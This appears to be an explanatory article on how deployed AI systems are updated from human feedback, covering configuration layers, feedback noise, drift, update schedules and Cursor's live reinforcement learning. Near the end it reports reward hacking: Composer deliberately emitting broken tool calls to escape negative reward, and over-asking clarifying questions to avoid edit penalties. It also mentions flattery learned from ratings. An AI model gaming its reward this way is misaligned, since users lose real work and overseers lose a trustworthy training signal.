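# Updating a deployed AI system from human feedback, and how often to do it

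## What can people change in a deployed AI system, and on what schedules?

Operators can keep changing an AI system after release, whether it is a chatbot, a coding assistant or a program that flags suspicious payments. The system's *configuration* is everything about it that they can change. They often decide what to change based on *feedback*, which is any human signal about how the system behaves, such as a rating, a correction, a complaint or an expert's review. They can act on each piece of feedback as it comes in, collect it and act on a fixed date, or wait until some measurement shows that a change is due.

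### From one thumbs-down to a new version

For example, a user might ask a chatbot when a museum closes, get last year's hours, and press the thumbs-down button. Collecting this feedback is the easy part. The operator's software stores the rating with the question and answer.

The next step is to interpret the feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of how the company updates ChatGPT, treats a thumbs-down as a usually reliable sign that something went wrong. But a thumbs-down doesn't identify the problem. The user may have objected to the hours, the tone, or getting four paragraphs when one line would have been enough.

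Then somebody has to decide whether the complaint merits a change, and what kind. The operators could add an instruction telling the chatbot to look up opening hours on the web. They could also retrain the model, using the feedback in a *reward signal*, a number that training is designed to increase. In OpenAI's description, the model produces responses to a prompt, each response is scored using the reward signals, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. User ratings can supply one such signal, alongside others for correctness, safety and agreement with the company's written principles.

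OpenAI then tests candidate models on fixed sets of questions, has experienced staff talk to them, and checks them for safety. Next it runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. If the results look good, OpenAI releases the model and monitors it, which produces new feedback and starts the loop again. Staff test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model, so the museum complaint affects the model only in combination with many others. OpenAI released five major updates this way in roughly the first year of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

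Much feedback is never used to update the system. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The daily traffic was too large to train on, so the engineers filtered it for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and capped each character's share of the conversations at 3%. Rules like these partly determine whose feedback counts. Some feedback is also never produced. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help unasked, points out that when such an assistant stays silent, nobody can observe whether the user needed help.

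### The layers of a configuration

People could respond to the museum complaint by changing any of several parts of the system. Which part they change largely determines how fast the change takes effect and how much damage a mistake can do.

| Layer | How quickly it can change | Whom a change reaches | How people undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-user memory: stored facts about one person | During a conversation | That person | The user edits or deletes the entry |
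| System prompt: standing instructions that precede every conversation | Hours | Everyone using the apps that carry the prompt | Operators restore the old text |
| Thresholds, filters and default settings | Hours to days | Everyone whose requests the setting governs | Operators restore the old value, once somebody notices |
| Weights: the numbers inside the model that training adjusts | Days to weeks, or hours in the fastest systems | Everyone using that model | Operators return to a stored earlier version |
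| Reward settings: which signals count in training, and how much | At the next training run | Everyone using the resulting model | Operators restore the setting and train again, or go back to older weights |
| Written principles: the document that sets out intended behaviour | Weeks to months | Users of every model that the operator trains or tests against them | Operators restore the text, then correct any model already trained on it |

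Users hold most of the control over a system's memory. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, the memory of its chatbot Claude was a summary refreshed daily until July 2026, when the company replaced it with separate entries that Claude updates during a conversation. Users have been able to edit or delete any of these entries since August. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), ChatGPT has a control that shows users some of the memories behind an answer, and users can correct or delete outdated ones.

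A system prompt reaches far more people, though not necessarily everyone. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's prompt updates apply to its own web, desktop and mobile apps but not to the API, which outside developers use to build on Claude. The main advantage of a system prompt is that it can be changed quickly. When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, it could change the system prompt within a night, while returning to the earlier weights took about 24 hours. Operators also use the prompt to compensate temporarily for what training has not yet covered. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic had removed a passage from Claude's prompt meant to stop the model from denying that Donald Trump was president. The newer model's training data ran to January 2026, so it no longer needed the reminder.

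Thresholds and filters are rules around the model. A filter can block the inputs or outputs that cause trouble, which the textbook chapter *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* lists as an alternative to retraining. A routing rule sends certain conversations to a different model; OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe one for conversations that show signs of acute distress. An operator can reverse a change to a setting almost at once, but only after someone notices the problem. The same notes report that on January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the default time one of its models spends reasoning before it answers, because users seemed to prefer faster replies, and accidentally also shortened the "Extended" setting meant for hard questions. OpenAI fixed the mistake on February 4, 25 days later.

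Changing a model's weights carries a different risk, which the textbook chapter calls catastrophic forgetting. Training on new material can overwrite what the model learned earlier, so a fix for opening hours could in principle make it worse at something nobody had complained about. This is one reason to test the whole model after a narrow change. Operators still update models fairly quickly. OpenAI updated the models behind ChatGPT's quick "Instant" answers on February 10, March 3 and March 16, 2026, and described the March 3 version as a direct response to user feedback on tone and relevance.

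Changes to reward settings and written principles reach users less directly, mostly through later training. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company starts from the principles in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and teaches models to apply them partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025 and then in August 2026.

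### Where the feedback comes from

*RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, a 2022 Interconnects essay, offers a rough rule that better kinds of feedback are scarcer. The rule holds up reasonably well.

*Paid raters* sit at the scarce end. They compare answers on request, so their judgements arrive when the operator commissions them, usually days or weeks after the behaviour in question. In return the operator controls who rates what. Nie and colleagues made annotators' preferences their main reward signal for this reason, having found that signals from ordinary users stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. They turned the comparisons into numbers with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ at

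$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,a)-r(x,b))}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the percentage, and a high score is no evidence that an answer is right. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also notes that in the underlying data, the winning answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

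*Explicit ratings by users* arrive within seconds or minutes and cost the operator nothing, but few people give them. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate of 1–3% of users, and there is no reason to expect that group to resemble the rest. Ratings can also favour agreeable answers, as OpenAI has found.

*Signals inferred from behaviour* are plentiful. They include a user rephrasing the question, correcting the answer, keeping a suggested line of code, or leaving. Some arrive almost immediately. Meta, for example, tried using whether the user wrote back within ten minutes. Others, such as user retention, take much longer. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of programmers' messages to a coding assistant, describes retention as a lagging signal that reveals dissatisfaction but not the reason for it. The study looked instead for praise and annoyance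 in the messages, and found one or the other in about 8% of conversations.

Such signals are hard to read correctly. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 real chatbot conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of the users' later messages, most of it negative. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model given the same task, missed nearly two thirds of the messages that contained feedback, and about four in ten of those it flagged contained none. Praise is also a doubtful guide. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, apparently because some users thank a chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused.

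Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, think this literature is too pessimistic. They built test cases with a known correct answer and found that a model given the user's feedback fixed the problem significantly more often than a model revising without it. Language models acting as judges often preferred the unfixed version, so feedback would look useless in any study that relied on them. These findings are compatible with the mixed results of Liu and colleagues, because a complaint can help repair one answer without being much use for others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured whether a complaint helps to repair the answer it refers to. Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on many complaints improves a model's answers to other questions, and found that it did for short questions but not for long, complex ones.

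*Expert and public judgement* is the slowest kind of feedback. According to OpenAI, mental health experts guided its October 2025 change to how GPT-5 Instant responds to people in distress, and the September 2025 revision of the Model Spec drew on a public consultation. People consulted in this way can explain what is wrong with an answer, which users can't do with a thumbs-down alone. But they are few, and their opinions may differ from those of everyday users.

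### Drift, lag and the three schedules

*Drift* is a change over time, in the world or in what people want, that makes a system's present configuration less suitable. Without drift, an operator could collect feedback for as long as it liked, fix the system once, and stop. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, defines drift statistically, assuming that each example at time $t$ comes from a source $S_t$, a probability distribution. Drift has occurred if $S_i \neq S_j$ for some two moments $i$ and $j$. Random variation within one unchanged source is noise and doesn't count as drift, however large it is.

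Žliobaitė's example is a newspaper reader called Kate. An assignment makes her suddenly interested in New Zealand meat prices. Her interest in property news grows gradually as she thinks about buying a flat. Her interest in the lives of racing drivers goes away and comes back, perhaps some days after a race, but nobody can be certain when. The gradual change is harder to detect because the first few property articles she opens look like noise.

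*Lag* is the time between such a change and the system's response to it. It consists of the wait for enough evidence and the time needed to train, test and release an update. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026), a simulation study of update schedules, accounts for the second part by keeping the old model in service until the new one is ready.

A *per-observation update* is a change made after each single piece of feedback. It keeps the wait for evidence as short as possible, but one criticism is that it causes *thrashing*, repeated changes back and forth that follow noise and bring no lasting improvement. For example, if half of a chatbot's users want answers of 100 words, half want 300, and each complaint moves the length by 20 words, the length will keep moving up and down for as long as people complain. Reading fifty complaints together would show that there are two groups of users who want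 different lengths.

The other fault is *gaming*, which means exploiting how feedback is counted to get a favourable update or rating. One person with an agenda can change the system if a single rating is enough to change it. Gaming can also happen without dishonest users. If flattering answers get more thumbs-up, training on those ratings will produce a more flattering model.

A *batch update* is a change made on a fixed schedule, using all the feedback gathered since the last one. Its drawback is lag. With $P$ days between batches and $L$ days from the close of a batch to release, if what people want changes at a random time, the system takes $P/2 + L$ days on average to reflect the change, and $P + L$ at worst. With a batch every four weeks and ten days of training and testing (invented figures), the lag is 24 days on average and 38 at worst. These estimates are optimistic because they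 assume that the first batch to close after a change fully captures it. If preferences change the day before a batch closes, 27 of its 28 days of feedback reflect the old preferences.

An *event-triggered update* is a change made when a stated condition, the *trigger*, is met, rather than on a schedule. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags. The difficulty is that someone must first write a policy on when an update is merited. One common trigger is that the average error over a recent window exceeds a threshold. Dasari notes that a low threshold causes updates in response to noise, while a high one lets errors accumulate. An operator also can't set the threshold permanently, since one that suits one period may trigger updates too often or too rarely in another, according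 to *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026). *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) says that, in principle, the policy should weigh the full cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes, and the models' future performance, which has to be forecast.

Real systems sit on a range between these types. "Per observation" usually means small, frequent batches. The Interconnects essay quotes ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, on a recommendation system that learns from users in real time. Its training servers take in each user's actions as they happen, but they copy what they have learned to the servers that users reach only periodically. The makers of the code editor Cursor release updated weights every few hours, which is also a batch schedule. Triggered updates also depend partly on time, because monitoring software has to gather minutes or days of data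 before it can make a comparison.

One system can follow more than one schedule. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* describes it as common practice to retrain a system fully every month or every year, with smaller updates in between when something urgent comes up.

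## How do noise and delay limit the speed of learning from feedback?

On any schedule, an operator has to decide how far each piece of feedback should move the system. Large moves respond quickly to both drift and noise, while small moves average out the noise but lag behind the drift. Engineers know this trade-off from adaptive filters, programs that keep re-estimating a changing quantity, such as the echo on a phone call. Yousef and Sayed (2001), in *A Unified Approach to the Steady-State and Tracking Analyses of Adaptive Filters*, describe the usual analysis, which lets the correct value drift at random and calculates how closely the filter follows it. The same calculation works for feedback on a chatbot.

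### One setting and a wandering target

Suppose a chatbot has a single adjustable setting, such as the length of its answers, and that its best value at time $t$ is $\theta_t$. Before the next report arrives, the best value moves by a random amount $w_t$ with mean zero and variance $q$. Each report is a noisy measurement $y_t = \theta_t + v_t$, where the noise $v_t$ has mean zero and variance $r$. (Part of this noise comes from people who answer the same question differently on different days.) The system moves its setting $x_t$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the report. This fraction is the step size:

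$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,(y_t - x_t).$$

Let $e_t = x_t - \theta_t$ be the error just before a report arrives. Then

$$e_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,e_t + \eta v_t - w_t.$$

The new error consists of what remains of the old one, a share of the latest report's noise, and the latest drift. These parts are independent, so their variances add. After a long run the mean squared error settles at a constant $E$, which must satisfy $E = (1-\eta)^2E + \eta^2 r + q$. Solving for $E$ gives

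$$E = \frac{\eta^2 r + q}{\eta(2-\eta)}.$$

When the step size $\eta$ is small, the error $E$ is roughly $\eta r/2 + q/(2\eta)$. As $\eta$ grows, the noise term $\eta r/2$ grows and the drift term $q/(2\eta)$ shrinks. The error is lowest, at about $\sqrt{qr}$, when $\eta$ is about $\sqrt{q/r}$, so quadrupling the drift variance $q$ doubles both the best step size and the minimum error. In *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners*, Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed (2020) prove an upper bound of this form for a wide class of learning algorithms.

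With the invented values $r = 1$ and $q = 0.0001$, a typical report is off by 1, while the best value moves by only about 0.01 between reports.

| Step $\eta$ | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.050 | 0.051 |

Following every report fully, with $\eta = 1$, is by far the worst of the three because the setting copies the last report, including all of its noise. The system never falls behind, but this helps little because the best value typically moves by only 0.1 over a hundred reports, a tenth of the error in a single report. With $\eta = 0.001$, the system does fall behind, because it is in effect averaging about a thousand reports, many of which describe what people wanted some time ago.

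A more elaborate average wouldn't help here. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains the economist John Muth's 1960 result that, for a target that wanders like this one, moving the estimate a constant fraction of the way towards each new observation forecasts as well as any weighted average of past observations can. In QuantEcon's example, the drift variance $q$ is 1 and the noise variance $r$ is 25. The best step is 0.181, which gives an error of 5.52. The rule of thumb $\sqrt{q/r}$ gives a step of 0.2 and an error of 5.56, less than 1% worse.

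The fraction has to stay constant because the target moves. If the target were fixed, the operator would do better to average all reports ever received, giving the hundredth report a weight of 1/100 and the ten-thousandth a weight of 1/10,000. But a system that learns this way responds less and less to new reports. *Non-asymptotic Error Bounds For Constant Stepsize Stochastic Approximation For Tracking Mobile Agents* (2018) points out that it eventually moves more slowly than its target and loses track of it. A very small constant step causes the same problem, and *Error Bounds and Applications for Stochastic Approximation with Non-Decaying Gain* (2020) criticises most earlier work for claiming that smaller constant steps reduce the tracking error.

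### Waiting for a batch

Now suppose that the operator collects $n$ reports, sets the chatbot to their average, and leaves it there while the next $n$ come in. Averaging reduces the noise to $r/n$. Drift adds to the error in two ways. The best value was moving while the reports came in, so their average is already out of date when the batch closes, by an amount with variance of about $qn/3$. It then keeps moving while the new setting is in service, which adds $qn/2$ on average. In total,

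$$E_{\text{batch}} \approx \frac{r}{n} + \frac{5qn}{6}.$$

The best batch size is $n = \sqrt{6r/(5q)}$. With the same invented values, this is about 110 reports. The error then averages about 0.018 over the life of each setting, rising from about 0.013 just after an update to 0.024 just before the next one. The batch size doesn't need to be exact, since a batch half or twice the ideal size increases the error by only 25%. Batches of 10 or 1,000 are much worse, with errors of about 0.10 and 0.08.

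The best batch system has about 1.8 times the error of the best gradual one, and this ratio is the same for any slow drift. The batch system does worse because it gives the oldest report in a batch as much weight as the newest, ignores all reports before the batch, and then does not change for 110 reports. If the operator instead updated after every ten reports, moving a tenth of the way towards their average, the error would be about 0.0105, almost as low as with updates after every report. The weight of each report therefore matters much more than the frequency of updates. A daily batch system can be more erratic than one that moves 1% after every report, if its batches are small and it moves all the way to each batch's average.

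Testing and release add a further delay. If a new setting takes $d$ steps to reach users, the best value drifts in the meantime and the error increases by $qd$. A delay of 200 steps adds 0.02, which raises the batch system's error from 0.018 to 0.038. The operator can't compensate by changing the batch size, because the extra term doesn't depend on $n$.

More feedback doesn't reduce the error from delay either. Suppose the service becomes so popular that reports arrive a hundred times as fast. The drift between two reports is then a hundred times smaller, and the best batch error drops from 0.018 to 0.0018. But the release still takes as long, people's wishes change just as much in that time, and the delay still adds 0.02. For a service with very many users, the time needed to train, test and release can easily matter more than noise.

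### Steady drift and repeated mistakes

Real drift may be harder to track than the random walk assumed here, in which moves in opposite directions partly cancel. If the best value moves by 0.01 in the *same* direction before every report, the average squared movement is still 0.0001, but the system settles $0.01/\eta$ behind. With $\eta = 0.01$ it is one unit behind, so a step that was close to ideal for random drift is now about as bad as copying every report. Vlaski and colleagues find more generally that the penalty for drift grows as $1/\eta^2$ when the drift has a direction, and as $1/\eta$ when it has none.

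Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, gives a guarantee that covers both cases. It allows any sequence of movements and depends only on the sum of their squares, $W$. In the notation used here, the total expected squared error over $T$ reports is at most

$$\frac{e_1^2}{\eta} + \frac{\eta r T}{2-\eta} + \frac{W}{\eta^2},$$

where the terms cover the starting error, the noise and the drift. For a system that starts with no error, the step that Khodadadian derives from a simplified version of this bound is $\eta = (2W/(rT))^{1/3}$. In the steady-drift example this is about 0.058 and leaves an error of about 0.06, compared with 1.0 for the smaller step. A cautious operator who suspects that preferences are moving in one direction should therefore use larger steps than $\sqrt{q/r}$ suggests.

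Khodadadian also shows that, over a certain range of drift, no method can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a constant factor, even one given all future reports in advance. But the constant is large (the guarantee is multiplied by 2 and the lower limit by 1/4,096), so an operator can't use the theorem to judge how close a particular system is to the best possible one.

The calculations so far treat each report's error as independent of the last, but if a popular post misdescribes how a chatbot works, hundreds of people may send in the same mistaken complaint. In one model that Khodadadian analyses, the correlation between two errors falls by a constant factor with each report that separates them. With a factor of 0.9 (again an illustration) and a step of 0.01, the error from noise rises from 0.005 to about 0.087. In a long average, about 19 such reports provide as much information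 as one independent report. With random drift, the best step falls to about 0.0023, which still leaves a total error of about 0.043. An operator who treats correlated complaints as independent will therefore use too large a step.

All of these recommendations require knowing the noise and the drift, and operators usually know neither. Khodadadian proposes running several estimates side by side, with steps of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and giving more weight to those with the smallest total error so far. For 10,000 reports this takes 15 estimates. The combined estimate's total squared error exceeds that of the best one by at most $8B^2\ln 15$, or about $22B^2$, where $B$ is the radius of the range in which the best value can lie. If $B = 3$, the excess is at most about 0.02 per report, which is twice the error of the best step in the first example. Over 100,000 reports this limit falls to about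 0.002.

But to score the estimates, the operator needs separate observations of the current best value that are correct on average, and these are hard to get. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the few users who give them don't qualify. A survey of randomly chosen users might come closer.

### How delay alone causes thrashing

A system can thrash even when users all want the same thing and their reports are all accurate, not just when users disagree or reports are noisy.

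In the model, people report what they want, such as "I'd like 200 words." Many real complaints only compare what people want with the behaviour of the version they saw, such as "this is 100 words too long." If the operator has changed the system since, applying the complaint to the current version corrects the same fault twice.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot's answers are 100 words too long. Each day, its operator applies the full correction from the previous day's complaints to the next day's version.

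| Day | Answers are | Correction applied for the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 words too long | None yet |
| 2 | 100 words too long | 100 shorter, from day 1's complaints |
| 3 | Right | 100 shorter, from day 2's complaints |
| 4 | 100 words too short | None, because day 3's users were content |
| 5 | 100 words too short | 100 longer, from day 4's complaints |
| 6 | Right | 100 longer, from day 5's complaints |
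| 7 | 100 words too long | None, because day 6's users were content |
| 8 | 100 words too long | 100 shorter, from day 7's complaints |

Day 7 repeats day 1, and the cycle goes on forever. The chatbot reaches the right length on day 3 and again on day 6, but each time the operator changes the length because of complaints about an earlier version.

If $x(t)$ is now the distance from the right value and corrections respond to behaviour $d$ steps old, the rule is

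$$x(t+1) = x(t) - \eta\,x(t-d).$$

The example has $d = 1$ and $\eta = 1$. Substituting $x(t) = z^t$ gives $z^{d+1} - z^d + \eta = 0$, and the error shrinks to zero if every solution $z$ has magnitude below 1. For $d = 1$ the equation is quadratic. Up to $\eta = 1/4$ its solutions are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error shrinks without overshooting. Above 1/4 they are complex numbers of magnitude $\sqrt{\eta}$, so the error swings between positive and negative. The swings fade if $\eta$ is below 1, stay the same size at exactly 1, and grow above it. With $\eta = 1.2$, answers that start 100 words too long become 140 words too short and later 191 words too long.

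Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, solve the equation for any delay. The system is stable only if

$$\eta < 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}\right).$$

The largest safe step is 2 with no delay, 1 for $d = 1$ and about 0.28 for $d = 5$. For long delays it is close to $\pi/(2d+1)$, so doubling the delay roughly halves it. With a 200-step delay it is 0.0078, so the step of 0.01 that was nearly ideal in the first example would produce ever wider swings.

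An operator can avoid the problem without slowing down so much by recording which version each complaint refers to. If a user says "100 words too long" about a version that gave 300-word answers, the user wants 200 words, however long the chatbot's answers are now. The operator can then work out a target from each complaint, and the delay adds only the extra drift $qd$. The operator can also wait for feedback on each change before making another.

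Giladi and colleagues studied how to train neural networks on many machines at once. In asynchronous training, each machine calculates a correction to the weights while the others are already changing them, so corrections arrive late, just as complaints do. To test their formula, the researchers trained an image-recognition network until it settled, then added a delay and looked for the largest step size at which it stayed settled. That step size was inversely proportional to the delay, as predicted. They also trained networks from the start with a delay of 32 updates. With the usual step size, one that sorted pictures into ten categories was right 10% of the time, no better than guessing. When they reduced the step size to allow for the delay, it was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a comparable network trained without delay.

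Momentum, a common training technique that moves each update partly in the direction of earlier ones, made the delay more harmful. In a larger image-recognition test, turning momentum off cut the accuracy lost to delay from 4.33 percentage points to 1.69. Momentum also hurts when the target moves, according to *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (2026), because the system keeps going in a direction that is no longer right.

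Recent results for language models agree on the main point but differ on how much a short delay matters. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) examines a popular reinforcement learning method in which the model that produces the answers is periodically updated to match the one being trained. The largest stable step is again roughly inversely proportional to the interval between these updates. A smaller step sometimes only postpones the collapse, so a training run that seems stable after a few days may still collapse later. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the delay that builds up while a model is writing an answer from the delay while the finished answer waits to be used, and finds that longer delays slow early learning.

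*DORA* (2026), which describes another such training system, reports more reassuring results. Answers from the current version of the model passed 58.9% of the time and answers one version old passed 55.6% of the time, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. This is decent evidence that slightly old answers are no worse in quality. It is weaker evidence about stability, because the system allowed a delay of at most three versions, and the simple equation remains stable at that delay for steps of up to 0.45.

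### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that errors in the reports average out to zero, but the errors in dishonest reports don't. If 5% of reports come from people who exaggerate by 2 units in the same direction, the setting ends up 0.1 away from the right value, whatever the step size. In the first example, that would roughly double the best achievable error. Collecting more feedback wouldn't help unless the additional reports were more honest.

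The model also assumes that the target moves independently of the system. But a chatbot that gives long answers may get its users used to them, or drive away those who wanted short ones. Either way, the reports can move towards the system's current setting, and the measured error can fall even though the system serves the original users no better.

Real systems have many settings, and a thumbs-down is a single signal about all of them. Vlaski and colleagues analyse such a case, where each observation is one number that depends on every setting. If the settings are equally easy to measure, the error from noise is proportional to the number of settings. With 100 settings and the same total drift and noise as in the first example, the best step falls from 0.01 to about 0.001, and the total error rises from 0.01 to about 0.1.

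If some settings affect the feedback much more than others, a single step size for all of them works badly. Giladi and colleagues' stability limit on the step size depends on the most sensitive direction. Vlaski and colleagues' bound depends on the least sensitive direction, where a step within that limit may be far too small to keep up with drift.

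## How does a system that updates several times a day work?

The best-documented case is Cursor, a code editor whose maker trained two of its models, Tab and Composer, on how programmers used them. Tab suggests the next edit while a programmer types. Composer is an agent that takes an instruction in words, then reads files, runs commands and edits the code itself. The company released a new version of Tab about every two hours in 2025, and of Composer as often as every five hours in 2026. Almost all the public evidence comes from the company itself.

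### Tab: accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor Tab runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows its suggestion, and the user either presses the Tab key to accept it or keeps typing. This gives Cursor feedback within moments, without users having to rate anything.

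Cursor wanted to show fewer bad suggestions, because they distract people. One way to do this is with a filter. In 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, used a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing when the score was below 15%. Cursor decided to train Tab itself to hold back. In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

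$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The suggestion is therefore worth showing only when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming the same traffic, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer suggestions that they would have rejected. If the acceptance rate was 30% before (an invented figure), then for every 100 suggestions users used to see, they accepted 30 and rejected 70. They now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49. Having fewer unwanted suggestions helps users concentrate, but these figures don't show that the accepted code got any better.

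### Why the feedback has to be fresh

Programmers' tastes don't change every two hours, so drift can't explain such a fast schedule. The explanation is the training method, which Jain calls policy gradient. Let $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ (a particular suggestion, or none) when the code is in state $s$, and let $R(s,a)$ be the reward. The average reward $J$ then changes with the weights according to

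$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,R(s,a)\big].$$

For each action, the trainer calculates which change in the weights would make that action more likely, multiplies it by the reward, and averages the results. The resulting update makes actions with high rewards more common and those with negative rewards rarer.

The formula requires the actions to come from the model being trained. Feedback on such actions is called *on-policy data*. After one update, the existing data comes from the previous version, so the new version has to reach users before the next update can be calculated the same way.

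Trainers can partly correct for old data by giving more weight to actions that the new version takes more often than the old one did. Suppose the old version made suggestion A 90% of the time and suggestion B 10% of the time in a given situation, while the new version makes each half the time. In 1,000 old examples, the 100 examples of B must carry half the total weight. By a standard estimate, the 1,000 examples are only as informative as about 360 fresh ones. Reweighting can't help with suggestions the old version never made.

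Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab and collect the data for the next step, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day. Tab receives an average of about 33 million requests every two hours.

Training data doesn't always have to be strictly fresh, as the *DORA* results suggested, and Cursor accepts some delay when Composer practises on simulated tasks. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies Cursor's training infrastructure, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that this delay may make learning a few percent less efficient but keeps the machines busy. The live system is stricter about using fresh data. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues warn in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that old data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it stops helping, much as the chatbot in the earlier example overshot the right length.

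### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor applied the same idea to Composer. In each cycle, Cursor first collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version. Its software converts users' reactions into reward signals, and the trainer uses these to calculate how to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new version through test suites, including CursorBench, its own set of programming tasks. These tests should reveal any serious loss of ability. If the results are good, Cursor releases the version to people who use Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model. Each cycle takes about five hours.

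Cursor keeps most of its reward formula secret. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes one way such a formula can work. Its method calculates a reward from keywords in the user's next message. The reward is lower if the user complains or repeats a preference and higher if the user moves on. The method then compares the reward with a running average for that user, so one more complaint from a habitual complainer has less effect. A misread reaction changes only that user's stored profile, whereas at Cursor it affects weights that everyone shares.

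Jackson and colleagues report that the live signal is noisy even when the data is on-policy, so each update needs a large batch. Simulated practice has an advantage because the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times. If 14 of 16 attempts fail, the task is probably hard, and the trainer can concentrate on what the two successful attempts did differently. A real user's request gets only one attempt, and if it fails, the trainer can't easily tell whether the model did badly or the task was hard. Suppose that 90% of the variation in reward comes from the difficulty of the task (again an invented figure). Comparing attempts at the same task removes that 90%, so live training would need about ten times as many attempts to measure the effect of a behaviour equally well. Good predictions of each task's difficulty would reduce the number of extra attempts needed.

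Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that live training also leaves processors idle for long periods while the system waits for fresh data. The model's mistakes during live training affect people who are trying to get work done. If the model is bad, users leave and provide no feedback, so Cursor first trains it on simulated tasks until it is good enough to release. Cassano thinks live training can only improve a model that is already good.

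Cursor A/B tested the result on Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, reported without error bars or sample sizes. The shorter delay may explain some of the drop in dissatisfaction. The first two measures are also probably close to what the reward counts, so they are better evidence that training increased the reward than that the reward was the right target.

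These effects are so small that an operator can learn little about a single update. Suppose that 10% of conversations contained a dissatisfied follow-up before the change, and that the 3.13% is a relative reduction. Cursor would need about 70,000 conversations with each version before the 95% margin of error was as small as the effect. A large service can collect that many. But if the improvement came in equal parts from twenty successive updates, measuring the effect of one update with the same relative precision would take 400 times as many conversations, or about 28 million with each version. Five hours is enough to catch an update that breaks something, but probably not to confirm that a typical update helped.

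### Two faults in the reward

Training on live use twice taught Composer to avoid penalties in ways that Cursor hadn't intended. The first case involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never received a negative reward.

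The arithmetic is the same as for Tab. Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the model has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt then earns −0.6 on average. A discarded example adds nothing to the policy-gradient average, just as if its reward were 0, so training favours a deliberately broken call over a real attempt. The reward of 0 for showing nothing gave Tab the restraint Cursor wanted, but Cursor had not meant to give Composer's broken calls a reward of 0. It fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

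The second, subtler fault was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, and a question contained no code to penalise. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the formula, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely Composer edited anything. Jackson and colleagues report that staff noticed the problem by monitoring the share of edits, then changed the reward, which stabilised the behaviour. They don't explain how anyone noticed the broken calls.

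### Do real users make exploits easier to catch?

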